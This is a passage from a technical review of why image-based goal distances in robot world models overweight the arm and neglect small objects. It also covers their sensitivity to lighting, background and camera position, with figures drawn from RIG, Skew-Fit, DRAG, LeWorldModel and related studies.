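At an exchange rate of 10, a hand 5 cm out of place raises the image distance ten times as much as an object that just misses its target. When the exchange rate is above 1, the agent lowers the image distance more by correcting the hand than by finishing the task.

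They repeated the measurement with raw pixels and with four general-purpose encoders: DINOv2, V-JEPA 2, CLIP and SigLIP. The last two learned to match pictures with captions. The table gives the range of per-task median exchange rates across the nine object tasks.

| Image representation | Exchange rate across nine object tasks |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 6.3 to 35 |
| DINOv2, SigLIP and V-JEPA 2 | roughly 2 to 14 |
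| CLIP | 1.0 on plate-slide, 1.9 to 16 on the other eight |

The learned encoders reduce the imbalance compared with raw pixels, but only one combination of encoder and task, CLIP on plate-slide, gives the two errors equal weight. With the planner that Terver and colleagues released, which uses DINOv2 features, the arm's error counts 2.6 to 14 times as much as the object's. When that planner also compares the robot's position readings with the goal's, the extra term can only add to the robot's share.

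The exact exchange rates depend on the two displacements in the definition. A stricter success threshold puts a smaller object displacement in the denominator, which raises the rate, and a 2 cm hand error would give a lower rate than a 5 cm one. The object displacement is also the smallest that still counts as a failure. A robot that copies the pose without touching the object usually leaves it further from the goal, and the image distance may increase more for that larger error. The exchange rate therefore shows how little the last few centimetres of the task affect the image distance, rather than how much the whole push affects it.

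Sakib and colleagues also compared real start and goal frames patch by patch. The patches that show the robot fill about half the image but account for 72 to 79% of the squared feature distance. If they fill exactly half, the average robot patch contributes about 2.6 to 3.8 times as much as the average non-robot patch. The remaining patches, which show the object, table and background, account for the other 21 to 28%.

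The encoding clearly still contains the object's position. A *linear probe*, a linear regression that predicts this position from the encoding, located the object on the same frozen DINOv2 features with an error of 0.14 to 0.77 times the success threshold. Errors at the low end are small enough to tell success from failure in nearly all cases, and even those at the high end are below the threshold.

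A probe can recover information that barely affects the distance because regression fits a separate weight to each number in the encoding, while the squared distance uses fixed weights. Suppose the first of an encoding's two numbers is ten times the hand's position in centimetres, and the second is the puck's position in centimetres. A regression recovers the puck's position perfectly by giving the first number a weight of zero and the second a weight of one. But the squared distance adds 100 times the squared hand error to the squared puck error, so a hand 1 cm out of place counts as much as a puck 10 cm out of place.

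### No success in 72 episodes

An imbalance in the distance might be harmless if the planner could compensate for it. Sakib and colleagues tested this with the released planner on six of the object tasks: pressing a button, pushing an object, opening a drawer, sliding a plate, turning a faucet and opening a window. Each task had 12 episodes of 100 steps. To rule out prediction errors, they replaced the learned predictor with a copy of the simulator. CEM ran every candidate plan in that copy, encoded the actual final frame, and scored it against the goal image. Each search drew 300 candidates per round for 15 rounds.

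The planner solved none of the 72 episodes. On two control tasks with the same objective and search, it solved 96% of episodes on reach-wall, where only the gripper's position counts, and 100% on drawer-close.

Because the simulator's predictions are exact, the learned world model cannot be responsible for this result. The search is harder to rule out. In Reach-wall, it can bring the arm to a pictured position, but a pushing task usually requires the hand to go somewhere else first. A more distant target also lowers success, even when the cost weighs the scene properly. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* reports a simulator test that scored plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their targets, without using images. Success still fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five steps away to twenty. The researchers point out that a useful move, such as bringing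 the gripper into position for a grasp, can temporarily increase the measured distance.

The same paper also reports partial success with a final goal image. A latent planner built on V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of the V-JEPA 2 encoder, received a picture of the completed task and replanned after every step. It succeeded in 30% of episodes when planning five steps ahead and 52% when planning thirty steps ahead. This planner differed from the one in the 72 episodes in its encoder, its distance and part of its task set. It also scored each plan by its closest approach to the goal image rather than by the last frame alone. Any of these differences could account for the higher rates.

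The exchange rate is therefore the more direct evidence that the arm outweighs the object. The 72 failures are what we would expect from such a cost, but the distance of the goal may have contributed as much to some of them. Sakib and colleagues found that the same cost worked far better with nearer targets from a demonstration. The success rate also doesn't show how many of the 72 episodes were false positives, meaning that they ended with the arm in the pose shown in the goal image.

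### The same problem in Push-T

Push-T has a pusher and a block but no robot arm. Sakib and colleagues report that LeWorldModel solved 89% of Push-T goals 25 steps ahead, 41% at 50 steps and 5% at 150 steps. In the long episodes, it often parked the pusher and left the block behind.

To find out why, they took pairs of neighbouring recorded states and checked how often the state with the smaller latent distance was closer to the goal. When they measured closeness over the whole scene, 91% of pairs were in the right order one move from the goal, and 74% were six moves away. They then measured closeness by the block alone, adding its position error to its angle error and counting one radian as 100 pixels. Over 289 goals, the latent distance ordered only 54% of pairs correctly, where guessing would give 50%. This is consistent with the planner's behaviour on goals 150 steps ahead, where only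 28% of its decisions reduced the block's true error.

The encoding again contains the missing information, since linear probes recovered the block's position with an R² of 0.98 and its angle with an R² of 0.92, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

For comparison, the researchers measured the number of moves to the goal along routes in the recorded data, which ordered the block's progress correctly 0.68 of the time. This route length's advantage over the latent distance looks less certain when the results are split by distance from the goal. The latent distance scored 0.80 near the goal, 0.50 in the middle range and 0.53 far away, while the route length scored 0.78, 0.55 and 0.53. None of these gaps exceeds 0.05, so they don't explain the overall gap of 0.14. The latent distance does track the block well near the goal, but hardly at all further out. The puck in the invented image behaves the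 same way, though the resemblance doesn't prove that lost overlap is the cause here.

Sakib and colleagues attribute the result to the moving pusher, which they say accounts for most of the change in the image. This is probably because the pusher moves at nearly every step while the block moves only on contact, so most differences between neighbouring frames come from the pusher. Size cannot be the reason, since the block covers more of the picture than the pusher does. If this explanation is right, an object can contribute less to an image distance for reasons other than covering fewer pixels.

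### Where the weighting does no harm

An image distance that responds mainly to the arm is suitable when the goal is a robot position, such as a gripper at a certain point in space or an arm folded into its resting pose. The 96% success rate on reach-wall is an example. The arm also can't outweigh an object in PointMaze and TwoRoom, which have no objects for the agent to move. Planners do fail in these mazes when the goal is far away, but that is because two places on opposite sides of a wall can look alike.

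The weighting is also harmless when the arm cannot reach the pose in the goal image without doing the task. This probably explains the 100% success rate on drawer-close. If the goal image shows the hand where the front of the open drawer is now, the hand can get there only by pushing the drawer shut. But when the task is to open a drawer, the hand can reach its final position without grasping the handle.

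Tasks that test both the hand and the object, such as Hara and Suzuki's stacking task, fall in between. An image distance that weights the arm heavily helps the agent place its hand but gives it little guidance on the object, and the episode counts as a failure unless both are in place.

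## How a reconstruction-trained encoder neglects small objects

In principle, a variational autoencoder could fix the defects of pixel distance. Only four quantities matter in the puck task, two coordinates for the hand and two for the puck, and an ideal code would hold only these. The puck's size in the image would then not affect the distance, and every centimetre of progress would reduce it, even when the puck was still far from its target.

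Nair and colleagues chose a VAE for RIG for similar reasons. They expected distances between its compact codes to reflect physical arrangements better than pixel differences do. They didn't expect this of an ordinary autoencoder, because it trains without the KL penalty and nothing in its training gives its distances a probabilistic meaning. In their tests, rewards based on one often led to no meaningful behaviour.

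### The reward comparison in RIG

Nair and colleagues compared three rewards on Visual Pusher, their simulated puck task. They kept the rest of RIG the same, so the policy received VAE codes in every case.

- **Euclidean latent distance** is RIG's own reward, the straight-line distance between two codes.
- **Mahalanobis latent distance** is the weighted form from which they derived that reward. It divides the difference in each number of the code by the encoder's standard deviation for that number.
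- **Pixel error** is the mean squared difference between the camera image and the goal image. RIG's practice goals are random codes with no photograph behind them, so the program used the VAE's decoder to draw a picture of each one.

Agents rewarded by Euclidean distance did significantly better than those rewarded by Mahalanobis distance and learned faster than those rewarded by pixel error. Across three simulated tasks, Euclidean distance matched or beat both. Nair and colleagues suspect that very small encoder variances made some Mahalanobis rewards extremely large and learning harder. For example, if two codes differ by 0.5 in one number, dividing by a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 5, while dividing by 0.01 gives 50.

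This comparison is weak evidence about whether any of the rewards gave the puck enough weight, because the test score included the arm's distance from its target as well as the puck's. The pixel reward also relied on the decoder's images, so a puck missing from the VAE's reconstruction would have been missing from the goal too.

A test on the real arm is more informative because the researchers measured the puck alone. Over 15 trials, RIG left the puck an average of 4.5 cm from its target, compared with 14.9 cm for a method that worked directly on pixels. The two methods differed in more than their rewards, but RIG is unlikely to have placed the puck this well if its encoding contained nothing about the puck.

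### What a small object is worth to the code

The VAE's reconstruction loss compares pixels, even though RIG's reward doesn't, and this loss largely determines what the code contains. In the made-up image from the previous section, the arm covers 400 pixels and the puck 16, so the same error per pixel adds 25 times as much to the loss for the arm as for the puck.

Suppose each pixel that the decoder gets wrong adds 0.6 nats to the reconstruction loss. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) If the code omits the puck's position, the decoder leaves the puck out of its picture and gets 16 pixels wrong, so coding the position reduces the loss by 16 × 0.6 = 9.6 nats. Omitting the arm's position makes 400 pixels wrong, so coding it reduces the loss by 400 × 0.6 = 240 nats.

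The cost of coding a position doesn't depend on the object's size. Picking out one of about 400 positions, such as the squares of a 20-by-20 grid, takes ln 400 ≈ 6 nats. The VAE's training objective multiplies this cost by β, so it pays to code a position only if

nats saved > 6β.

| β | Cost of coding one position | Puck (saves 9.6 nats) | Arm (saves 240 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 nats | Kept | Kept |
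| 2 | 12 nats | Dropped | Kept |
| 20 | 120 nats | Dropped | Kept |
| 40 | 240 nats | Dropped | Breaks even |

Encoding the puck lowers the VAE's training loss only when β is below 1.6, while for the arm the limit is 40. The arm's limit is 25 times the puck's, and its area is also 25 times as large. The VAE weights objects by size because its training compares images pixel by pixel.

A real VAE can also store a rough position, but this reduces reconstruction error more for a large object than for a small one. If the code specifies each position only to within 10 pixels, an arm drawn at the best guess still covers over half of the real arm on average. A puck 4 pixels wide, drawn the same way, usually misses the real puck altogether, so storing the puck's position does little to reduce the error until that position is quite precise.

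The thresholds in this example don't carry over to published values of β, because they depend on the image's resolution and contrast and on how the program scales the pixel loss. If the resolution doubles, for instance, the puck covers 64 pixels, and encoding its position lowers the reconstruction loss by 38.4 nats. If the position still takes 6 nats to encode, the encoder keeps it up to a β of 6.4.

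*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) supports the general pattern with experiments. It describes a model whose code could carry more information as training went on, and tracks which properties of a simple shape the code captured. The code captured only position up to about 6 nats, then added size at 7.3 nats, the shape's identity at 15.4 and rotation at 23.8. This order fits the calculation, since drawing a shape in the wrong place usually gets more pixels wrong than drawing it at the wrong angle. However, the experiments compared properties of a single object rather than a large object and a small one.

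A high β can also make the encoder stop using some of the numbers in its code. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports that on images with five varying properties, a β of 4 left three to five of the code's ten numbers unused. This did no harm, because enough numbers remained for the five properties. On datasets with seven to ten varying properties, which left few numbers to spare, the β-VAE did worse than a standard VAE.

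### Dropped from the code, or kept with little weight

An encoder can neglect the puck in two ways that call for different remedies. The first is to drop the puck from the code, so that two scenes that differ only in the puck's position receive the same code. No distance computed from these codes can separate the two scenes. A linear probe for the puck's position will fail, and the only remedy is a different encoder. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) gives a usable test for single numbers in a code, which counts a number as "collapsed" if its average KL divergence stays below a small threshold. Such a number carries almost no information about the image.

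The encoder may also retain information about the puck that has little effect on the distance between codes, as the DINOv2 and LeWorldModel encoders did in the previous section, though neither is trained to reconstruct images. If so, using a different distance on the same codes might be enough to fix the problem.

In a VAE, a rising β can turn little weight into none. The simplest case, a linear encoder and decoder with a separate number in the code for each property of the scene, has an exact solution. Let λ be the variance that a property causes in the image, measured in units of the decoder's noise variance. After training, the encoder's variance for that property is β/λ, and the codes of different images spread out with a standard deviation of

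√(1 − β/λ).

This spread determines how much a typical error in the property adds to the Euclidean distance. Suppose λ is 250 for the arm and 10 for the puck, again a ratio of 25. At a β of 1, the spreads are 0.998 and 0.95, so the two count almost equally. At a β of 9, they are 0.98 and 0.32, so the arm counts about three times as much. At a β of 10, the puck's spread reaches zero, and the code contains no information about the puck.

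A VAE with a low enough β can therefore correct most of the imbalance between arm and puck, at least in this idealised case, but the Mahalanobis distance would bring much of it back. At a β of 5, the encoder's standard deviation is 0.14 for the arm and 0.71 for the puck. The Mahalanobis distance divides the spreads by these figures, so a typical arm error counts seven times as much as a typical puck error, compared with 1.4 times under the Euclidean distance. This may be a second reason why the Mahalanobis reward did worse in RIG, although RIG's networks are not linear.

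### The arm in place and the puck left behind

The Skew-Fit policy that Wang and colleagues tested in *ROLL* is the clearest documented case of this neglect. Skew-Fit, introduced in 2019, keeps RIG's whole-scene reward but gives extra weight to rarely seen images, both when training the VAE and when choosing practice goals.

In two of the test tasks, hurdles divide the table into a left and a right corridor. The hand and the puck both start on the right. The goal image shows the puck in the left corridor and the hand in the right one, at least 10 cm apart. To complete the task, the arm has to push the puck around the dividing hurdle and then come back. But it can match its own part of the goal image by staying in the right corridor, where the hand's target is 4 to 15 cm from its starting point.

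The Skew-Fit policy always took the second course according to the main text of *ROLL*, but only "often" did so according to the caption to its example images. Wang and colleagues don't count the episodes. Their learning curves show the median final distance of the object alone across six training runs, and Skew-Fit did especially badly on the two hurdle tasks. A reward computed from the object alone did much better on four of the five tasks. On the fifth, opening a door, the two rewards led to similar final results, probably because the hand has to move with the door.

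For each of the five tasks, Wang and colleagues also plotted the latent distance between one goal image and a set of other images against the object's true distance from the goal. They made these plots with both the whole-scene VAE and a VAE that received only the object's pixels. The latent distance from the object-only VAE followed the true distance much more closely in all five tasks. The plots support their diagnosis, but they cover only one goal image per task and include no correlation coefficients.

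The plots also don't show whether the whole-scene VAE dropped the puck's position or kept it with little weight, since the arm's position would scatter the points either way. The settings make it less likely that the VAE dropped the puck entirely. In the puck tasks, the whole-scene and object-only VAEs both used a β of 20 on images of 48 by 48 pixels, and the object-only VAE still tracked the puck. In the hurdle tasks, the whole-scene code had six numbers, more than the four coordinates of the hand and puck.

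Training images may explain part of the difference. The object-only VAE trained on 2,000 images in which the researchers had placed the object at random. The whole-scene VAE trained first on 2,000 images from random arm movements, and later on images from practice as well. Random movements rarely get a puck around a hurdle, so the whole-scene VAE probably trained on fewer puck positions, at least at first.

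### Arrangements missing from the training images

Nair and colleagues warned that an improving policy can reach states absent from the VAE's training data, and that these states may receive "arbitrary encodings". Latent distance is then not a reliable measure of physical distance. An unfamiliar state's encoding may happen to be far from the goal embedding, or close to it, which would produce a false positive.

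This is why RIG keeps training its VAE during practice. In one test, the researchers skipped the initial training and updated the VAE every 3,000 steps on whatever the agent had seen. The resulting policies were good, and much better than those with an untrained VAE, although the pushing task in this test used a narrower range of goals.

Continued training can fail to fill gaps in what the VAE represents, because the agent draws its practice goals from the same VAE. If the VAE has no codes for part of the environment, the agent gets no goals there, rarely visits it, and doesn't collect the images the VAE would need to learn it. *Imagine Beyond!* (Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier, 2025) reports this failure in simulated mazes, where RIG got stuck at the first U-turn and its VAE never learned meaningful codes for the area beyond.

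Their method, DRAG, applies *distributionally robust optimisation*, which trains a model for the worst case among a set of plausible data distributions. A second network f looks at each image in a batch of n and assigns it the weight

r(xᵢ) = n · exp f(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp f(xⱼ),

so that the weights average 1. This network learns to put more weight on images that the VAE models badly, with a penalty for moving too far from equal weights. The VAE then trains on the weighted images. Skew-Fit turns out to be a special case that computes each weight directly from the VAE's current estimate of how probable the image is. Those weights can change abruptly from one update to the next, which Castanet and colleagues blame for Skew-Fit's instability. A network tends to give similar images similar weights, so its weights change more smoothly.

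The experiments tested DRAG on four mazes and on a Meta-World reaching task in which walls enclose the gripper, with six training runs per environment. The score was the percentage of evenly spread test goals that the agent reached, judged by its true position. In the mazes, which measure 6 by 6 units, the agent had to come within 0.15 units of the goal. DRAG reached about 80% of the goals on average. RIG stayed below 60% even with the best of four added methods for choosing practice goals. Skew-Fit often got past the bottleneck, but not reliably.

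DRAG improves coverage of unfamiliar states, but it probably does less for small objects. Its weights apply to whole images and multiply the reconstruction loss and the KL penalty alike. If encoding a puck lowers the reconstruction loss by 9.6 nats but raises the KL penalty by 12, doubling both figures still leaves the total loss higher than if the puck were ignored. The experiments don't test this, since none of the tasks has an object to move. In the mazes, only a red dot moves, so it has no larger moving object to compete with. Castanet and colleagues also acknowledge that their work doesn't settle how to tell whether an agent has truly achieved a goal. Their agent still earns its reward whenever the latent distance falls below a threshold.

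### Small objects in recent world models

Researchers still report the same neglect in world models from 2025 and 2026. Most of this work concerns agents that receive an ordinary task reward, so it tests whether the encoder retains small objects, not whether a goal distance gives them enough weight. Islam and Huber (2026) argue in *TaskSense* that standard benchmarks hide the problem because their backgrounds don't move and the objects that matter fill much of the picture. Separating the scene into objects doesn't necessarily solve it. *Contextual Graph Representations for Task-Driven 3D Perception and Planning* (2026) points out that slot attention, a method that represents objects separately, still trains on a loss that weights all pixels equally, so missing a small but important part of the scene barely increases the loss.

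In *R2-Dreamer*, Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of size by shrinking the important objects in five simulated control tasks. For example, they reduced a ball to a twelfth of its original size and the target for a two-jointed arm to a third. They compared DreamerV3, a widely used agent whose world model learns by reconstructing images, with a version that has no decoder and instead trains the model's internal state to predict the features that the encoder extracts from the image. The loss uses correlations between standardised features, so features whose values vary more widely don't count for more.

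The agents with and without a decoder performed about equally well on 20 standard tasks, but the one without a decoder did substantially better on the five tasks with shrunken objects. This suggests that reconstruction hurts performance when the important objects are small. Removing the decoder isn't sufficient, though, because the new agent also beat other decoder-free agents that train on randomly shifted images. When Morihira and colleagues added such shifts to the new agent, its performance on the small objects fell significantly.

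Large video models may have the same weakness. In an example from *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark of physical understanding, a ball disappears from the Cosmos model's reconstruction of a video after a few frames, although it is still visible in the original. The researchers speculate that the ball was too small for the model's encoder to retain. They had also cut the frame rate drastically, and the video was unlike the model's training data.

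The most direct evidence comes from changing how much a small object counts in the loss. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, examined five world models of the video game Pong. All five showed clear errors in the frames they generated, including balls that vanished or changed direction for no reason. The researchers then added a second loss that covers only the ball:

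L_ball = Σₚ mₚ(xₚ − x̂ₚ)² / max(1, Σₚ mₚ),

where xₚ is a value in the real image, x̂ₚ the model's version of it, and mₚ is 1 on the ball and 0 elsewhere. Dividing by the ball's area gives an average error, so a small ball counts as much as a large one would.

They trained each model with and without this loss on the same 100,000 steps of recorded play. They then trained a new policy entirely inside each finished model and tested it in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

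| World model | Score without the ball loss | Score with the ball loss |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −19.2 | −13.4 |
| DIAMOND | −9.6 | −1.0 |
| TWISTER | −20.3 | −8.3 |
| Simulus | −16.8 | −5.1 |
| STORM | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Four of the five models improved, which is good evidence that the ordinary loss had given the ball too little weight. The sizes of the gains are less certain, because each score averages only three training runs, and TWISTER's runs with the ball loss differed widely. Lu and colleagues also chose the strength of the new loss for each model using the same kind of score they report, which favours the new loss somewhat. A clearer ball doesn't fix STORM's main fault, which was that its frames responded poorly to the player's actions.

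The ball loss also requires a person to decide in advance that the ball matters. *StarWM* (2026) avoids this by learning which image regions to reconstruct, but it selects them on a grid of 8 by 8 cells, which can be too coarse for tiny objects.

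## Sensitivity to lighting, background and camera position

An image distance can also change when nothing relevant has happened in the scene. If the sun comes out, the camera adjusts its exposure, or somebody leaves a mug at the edge of the table, the current view matches the goal image less well, even though the robot and the puck haven't moved.

### What a brightness shift does to the distance

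In the made-up image used earlier, a puck off its target adds 32 to the squared pixel distance. Suppose the image measures 100 by 100 pixels and the room becomes brighter, which adds 0.1 to every pixel. The squared distance grows by 10,000 × 0.1² = 100, about three times the puck's contribution. An increase of about 0.057 per pixel would match the puck's contribution. The brightness change is small at each pixel, but it affects all 10,000 pixels, while the displaced puck affects 32. A higher resolution doesn't help, because it multiplies both contributions by the same factor.

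A small camera movement has a similar effect. If the picture shifts sideways by one pixel, the edges of the arm add 40 and the edges of the puck add 8. Together they add 48, which is again more than leaving the puck off target adds, and a patterned table would raise the total further.

One consequence is a false negative. Suppose someone photographs the goal on a dull day and the robot completes the task on a bright one. The final distance is 100 even though everything is in place. On a dull day, a robot that put its arm in the right position but never touched the puck would finish at a distance of 32. Any threshold that accepts the finished task in bright light therefore also accepts the unfinished one in dull light.

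A uniform shift doesn't necessarily make the robot choose worse actions, though. Let x be the current image, g the goal image, δ the shift and N the number of pixels. Then

Σ(x + δ − g)² = Σ(x − g)² + 2δ Σ(x − g) + Nδ².

Moving objects without hiding any leaves the picture's total brightness unchanged, so the middle term is zero. The last term is the same for every outcome, so all the scores get worse by 100 and a planner still ranks the outcomes in the same order.

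The ranking can change when the robot's own actions alter the light, for example when the arm casts a shadow. So that shadows can darken the table, this example uses dark objects on a white table, which leaves the squared differences unchanged. The arm's shadow covers 20 by 20 pixels and darkens them by 0.3. If it doesn't overlap the shadow in the goal image, the two shadows together cover 800 pixels and add 800 × 0.3² = 72 to the sum of squared differences. Two plans can bring the arm's outline to the right place but hold the arm at different heights, so that their shadows fall in different places.

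| Final state (illustrative) | Puck's share | Shadow's share | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puck on target, shadow in the wrong place | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Puck not moved, shadow as in the goal image | 32 | 0 | 32 |

The planner prefers the plan that leaves the puck behind, because it happens to reproduce the shadow.

With a learned encoder, even a uniform change in brightness can alter which states rank closest to the goal, because the encoder's response to brightness isn't simply additive. The encoder can also fail when the goal image and the current view are brightened or darkened equally. The change then cancels out in a pixel distance, but both images may differ from everything in the encoder's training data.

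### Two responses from 2019

In *Unsupervised Visuomotor Control through Distributional Planning Networks*, Yu, Shevchuk and colleagues (2019) noted that small changes in lighting, differences in camera exposure and distracting objects affect pixel error. They wanted an encoder unaffected by any change the robot's actions didn't cause.

The network learns from recordings of random movements, each with a first image, a sequence of actions and a last image. Random movements can serve as training examples because each sequence shows one way to reach the state in which it ended. The network encodes both images and searches for actions whose predicted result is close to the encoding of the last image. Training adjusts the network so that this search is more likely to recover the actions the robot took. Since many sequences can lead to the same image, the network produces a probability distribution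 over sequences rather than a single sequence.

A change in sunlight contains no information about what the robot did, so this kind of training does little to make the encoder represent it. The arm's shadow does contain such information because it moves with the arm, so the training would probably not remove the shadow problem in the example above.

Nair, Pong and colleagues (2019), in *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning*, separated what varies between episodes from what changes within one. Their *context-conditioned VAE* has two encoders. One turns the first image of the episode, s₀, into a context code z_c. The other turns the current image, s_t, into a code z_t, with the context available as an extra input. Training minimises

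−E[log p(s_t | z_t, z_c)] + β · KL(q(z_t | s_t, z_c) ‖ p(z)) − log p(s₀ | z_c).

The first term rewards rebuilding the current image from both codes, and the last rewards rebuilding the first image from the context code z_c alone. The middle term penalizes information in z_t but not in z_c. The best solution under this objective is therefore to store the puck's colour, the background and the brightness in z_c, and to use z_t only for what changes during the episode, such as the puck's position.

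At test time, the program encodes the goal image with the same first image as context to get a code z_g. The reward is the distance between the combined codes (z_t, z_c) and (z_g, z_c). Both contain the same z_c, so the distance reduces to ‖z_t − z_g‖.

In simulation, Nair and colleagues gave the puck a random colour in every episode. RIG with an ordinary VAE never improved on its initial random policy, while the version with context performed nearly as well as an agent that received the true positions. The results were similar in a navigation task with a randomly coloured dot and 15 arrangements of walls, although the version with context needed more training there.

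The gain on a real Sawyer arm was smaller. The arm pushed 20 different objects, one at a time, and the median distance between object and target fell from 17.1 cm to 14.0 cm. This difference is weak evidence, because each method had only ten measured runs and the standard deviation was about 7 to 8 cm. The tests also don't isolate the effect of a better distance measure, because the context improves the practice goals too. An ordinary VAE may generate a goal that shows a red puck when only a blue one is on the table.

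To cope with changing daylight, the researchers applied random colour changes to the pairs of first and current images during training. The images the model then generated kept the brightness of the first image. This works when the light stays constant during an episode. If the goal photograph was taken on a brighter day, the context doesn't include the extra brightness, which may then be encoded in z_g and affect the distance.

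### Appearance tests on LeWorldModel

Zeng and colleagues measured how often a change of appearance upsets LeWorldModel's distances. Their test uses an image x, a physically similar image n and a physically different image f. A comparison counts only if the encoder initially gets it right by placing x closer to n than to f. The researchers then apply the same change T to all three images and record an invariance failure if

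d(Tx, Tn) ≥ d(Tx, Tf).

They repeated this with a brightness change, a colour tint and a faint checkerboard pattern, each at three strengths, and averaged the nine failure rates. They compared LeWorldModel with their own version, PhyLatent, which has the same architecture and planner but several additional training losses. One penalises any change in a frame's encoding caused by random shifts in the frame's brightness or colour. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to reach a given pose.

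| Task | LeWorldModel, failure rate | PhyLatent, failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Cube | 19.58% | 10.99% |
| TwoRoom | 17.18% | 4.69% |
| Reacher | 18.58% | 7.66% |
| Push-T | 9.86% | 3.38% |

On Cube, nearly all of the improvement came from the tint and the checkerboard. At the strongest setting, PhyLatent reduced the failure rate from 36.6% to 18.6% for the tint and from 37.2% to 27.0% for the checkerboard. For brightness, the rate barely changed, from 8.0% to 7.8%.

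The invariance loss's contribution is also unclear. Training PhyLatent without it lowered the failure rate on Cube slightly further, to 9.67%, and changed planning success only from 81.67% to 80.67%, so the improvement on Cube must come from the other losses. The invariance loss mattered much more on Reacher, where removing it raised the failure rate to 17.05% and lowered planning success from 82.17% to 63.17%.

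A failed comparison between three images doesn't always lead to a failed task, so Zeng and colleagues also examined a single decision on Cube. With altered images, LeWorldModel failed to place the cube within the 50 steps allowed. The researchers then restored the simulator to the start of the run and gave the planner the unaltered current and goal images for the first planning call only. They kept the robot, the cube, the target and the planner's random numbers the same. The run succeeded at step 21, before the first 25-step plan ended, so the success came entirely from that plan. The case shows that appearance alone can decide the outcome, but the researchers selected it as an illustration, so it can't be used to estimate how common such decisions are.

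Their planning tests better show the overall effect. They altered both the current view and the goal image by adding either a horizontal colour gradient, which they call a background change, or a wavy texture. Neither changed any colour channel by more than 5% of its full range. Each figure below is the success rate over 150 episodes.

| Task | Model | Original images | Colour gradient | Wavy texture |
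|---|---|---|---|---|
| OGBench-Cube | LeWorldModel | 72.7% | 54.7% | 58.0% |
| | PhyLatent | 78.7% | 72.7% | 78.0% |
| TwoRoom | LeWorldModel | 85.3% | 47.3% | 77.3% |
| | PhyLatent | 95.3% | 22.7% | 44.7% |
| Reacher | LeWorldModel | 80.7% | 63.3% | 82.7% |
| | PhyLatent | 74.7% | 28.0% | 44.7% |
| Push-T | LeWorldModel | 86.0% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| | PhyLatent | 84.0% | 77.3% | 81.3% |

PhyLatent was more robust than LeWorldModel on Cube but much less robust on TwoRoom and Reacher, even though it had the lower invariance failure rate on all three. That rate covers only brightness, tint and checkerboard changes, so a low rate doesn't guarantee robustness to a gradient. On Push-T, neither the checkerboard nor the gradient did much harm, but a tint cut LeWorldModel's success from 86% to 38% and PhyLatent's from 84% to 71.3%.

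### Changed colours and moving distractors

In *stable-worldmodel*, a software platform for testing world models, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence on colour. With Push-T goals taken from recordings of a random policy, LeWorldModel succeeded 50.8% of the time in the usual colours. Changing the block's colour reduced this to 22%, changing the pusher's to 12%, and changing the background's to 6%.

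Maes and colleagues also tried many background colours. Success stayed high when the background was close to white, its usual colour, or shifted towards green, the usual colour of the target marker. It collapsed as the background became strongly red, blue or purple. They suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between objects and background. The tests covered the whole planner, so they don't show whether it failed because the embedding distance was misleading or because the model made bad predictions about unfamiliar images.

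A general-purpose encoder can also be sensitive to the background. In *JEPA-Bisim*, Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026) tested DINO-WM with its DINOv2 encoder. In PointMaze, it succeeded in 80% of episodes with the original background, 72% after a slight change and 48% with a strong colour gradient. With coloured dots moving through the maze, it still succeeded in 78%. On Push-T, similar dots cut success from 48% to 12%, although the model in that test had been trained on only 1,000 samples.

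In PointMaze images, the first principal component of the features, which is the direction in which the features vary most, mainly reflected the background and layout. A distance that weights every direction equally will therefore respond strongly to a change in the background.

Adding varied backgrounds to the training data only partly helped. Toso and colleagues changed the background in 40% of DINO-WM's PointMaze training data. The model's success rate then didn't drop under the two mildest background changes, but it still fell from 82% to 64% under the strong gradient, which went beyond the variation in the training data. Their own method, which trains an additional encoder to place states close together when they lead to similar next states, kept its 78% success rate under the same gradient.

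Motion elsewhere in the scene can also change the goal distance while the agent's pose and the goal remain the same (*Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, 2026). *World Models with Configurable Perception* (2026) tested planners with eight levels of moving distractors on TwoRoom, Push-T and OGBench-Cube. Training the existing models at the same level of distraction as the test didn't reliably restore their performance, especially at the higher levels. If several similar objects all move in plausible ways, a model can't learn from more footage of them which one the task is about. The paper's own model therefore also takes a description of the task as input and uses it to select what to represent.

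### Camera position in V-JEPA 2-AC

The camera problem reported in *V-JEPA 2* affects the model's predictions more than it affects the distance between embeddings. The robot's commands specify movements along fixed axes, such as 5 cm forwards from its base. To predict how a movement will look, the model must infer the directions of these axes from the image, because it isn't given the camera's position. The robot's base is often out of view, so the image may not contain enough information to do this.

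Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions by hand, chose one that worked well, and kept it for all their experiments. They had trained the model only on views from the left of the robot. Training on both left and right views, without labeling which was which, made the model perform worse.

They also measured the error. They placed the camera at angles between about 35 and 85 degrees around the table, where 0 degrees is the robot's base and 90 degrees is to its left. At each position, the arm made 200 random horizontal movements of about 5 cm. For each movement, they took the image before it as the current view and the image after it as the goal, and found the action that the model considered best. If A contains these inferred actions and B the real ones, the matrix W that minimises

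‖AW − B‖

shows how the two sets are related. Apart from a change of scale, W was close to a rotation, and its angle changed almost linearly with the camera's position.

A 30-degree rotation, for example, would turn an intended 5 cm step towards the goal into 4.3 cm of progress and 2.5 cm of sideways drift. V-JEPA 2-AC can correct much of this error because it takes a new picture after every action. In the reaching tests, it always brought the arm within 4 cm of the goal, but by a less direct route than necessary. A planner that carries out 25 steps before taking another picture would have fewer chances to correct its course.

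Because the error is systematic, the researchers suggest a simple calibration, though they did not use it in their experiments. The robot would make some random movements, compute W, and rotate all its later actions accordingly. This would correct the direction of movement for a fixed camera, but it would not help if the camera moved after someone took the goal photograph, because the current image would then differ from the photograph even with the task complete.

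### Goals that depend on light or colour

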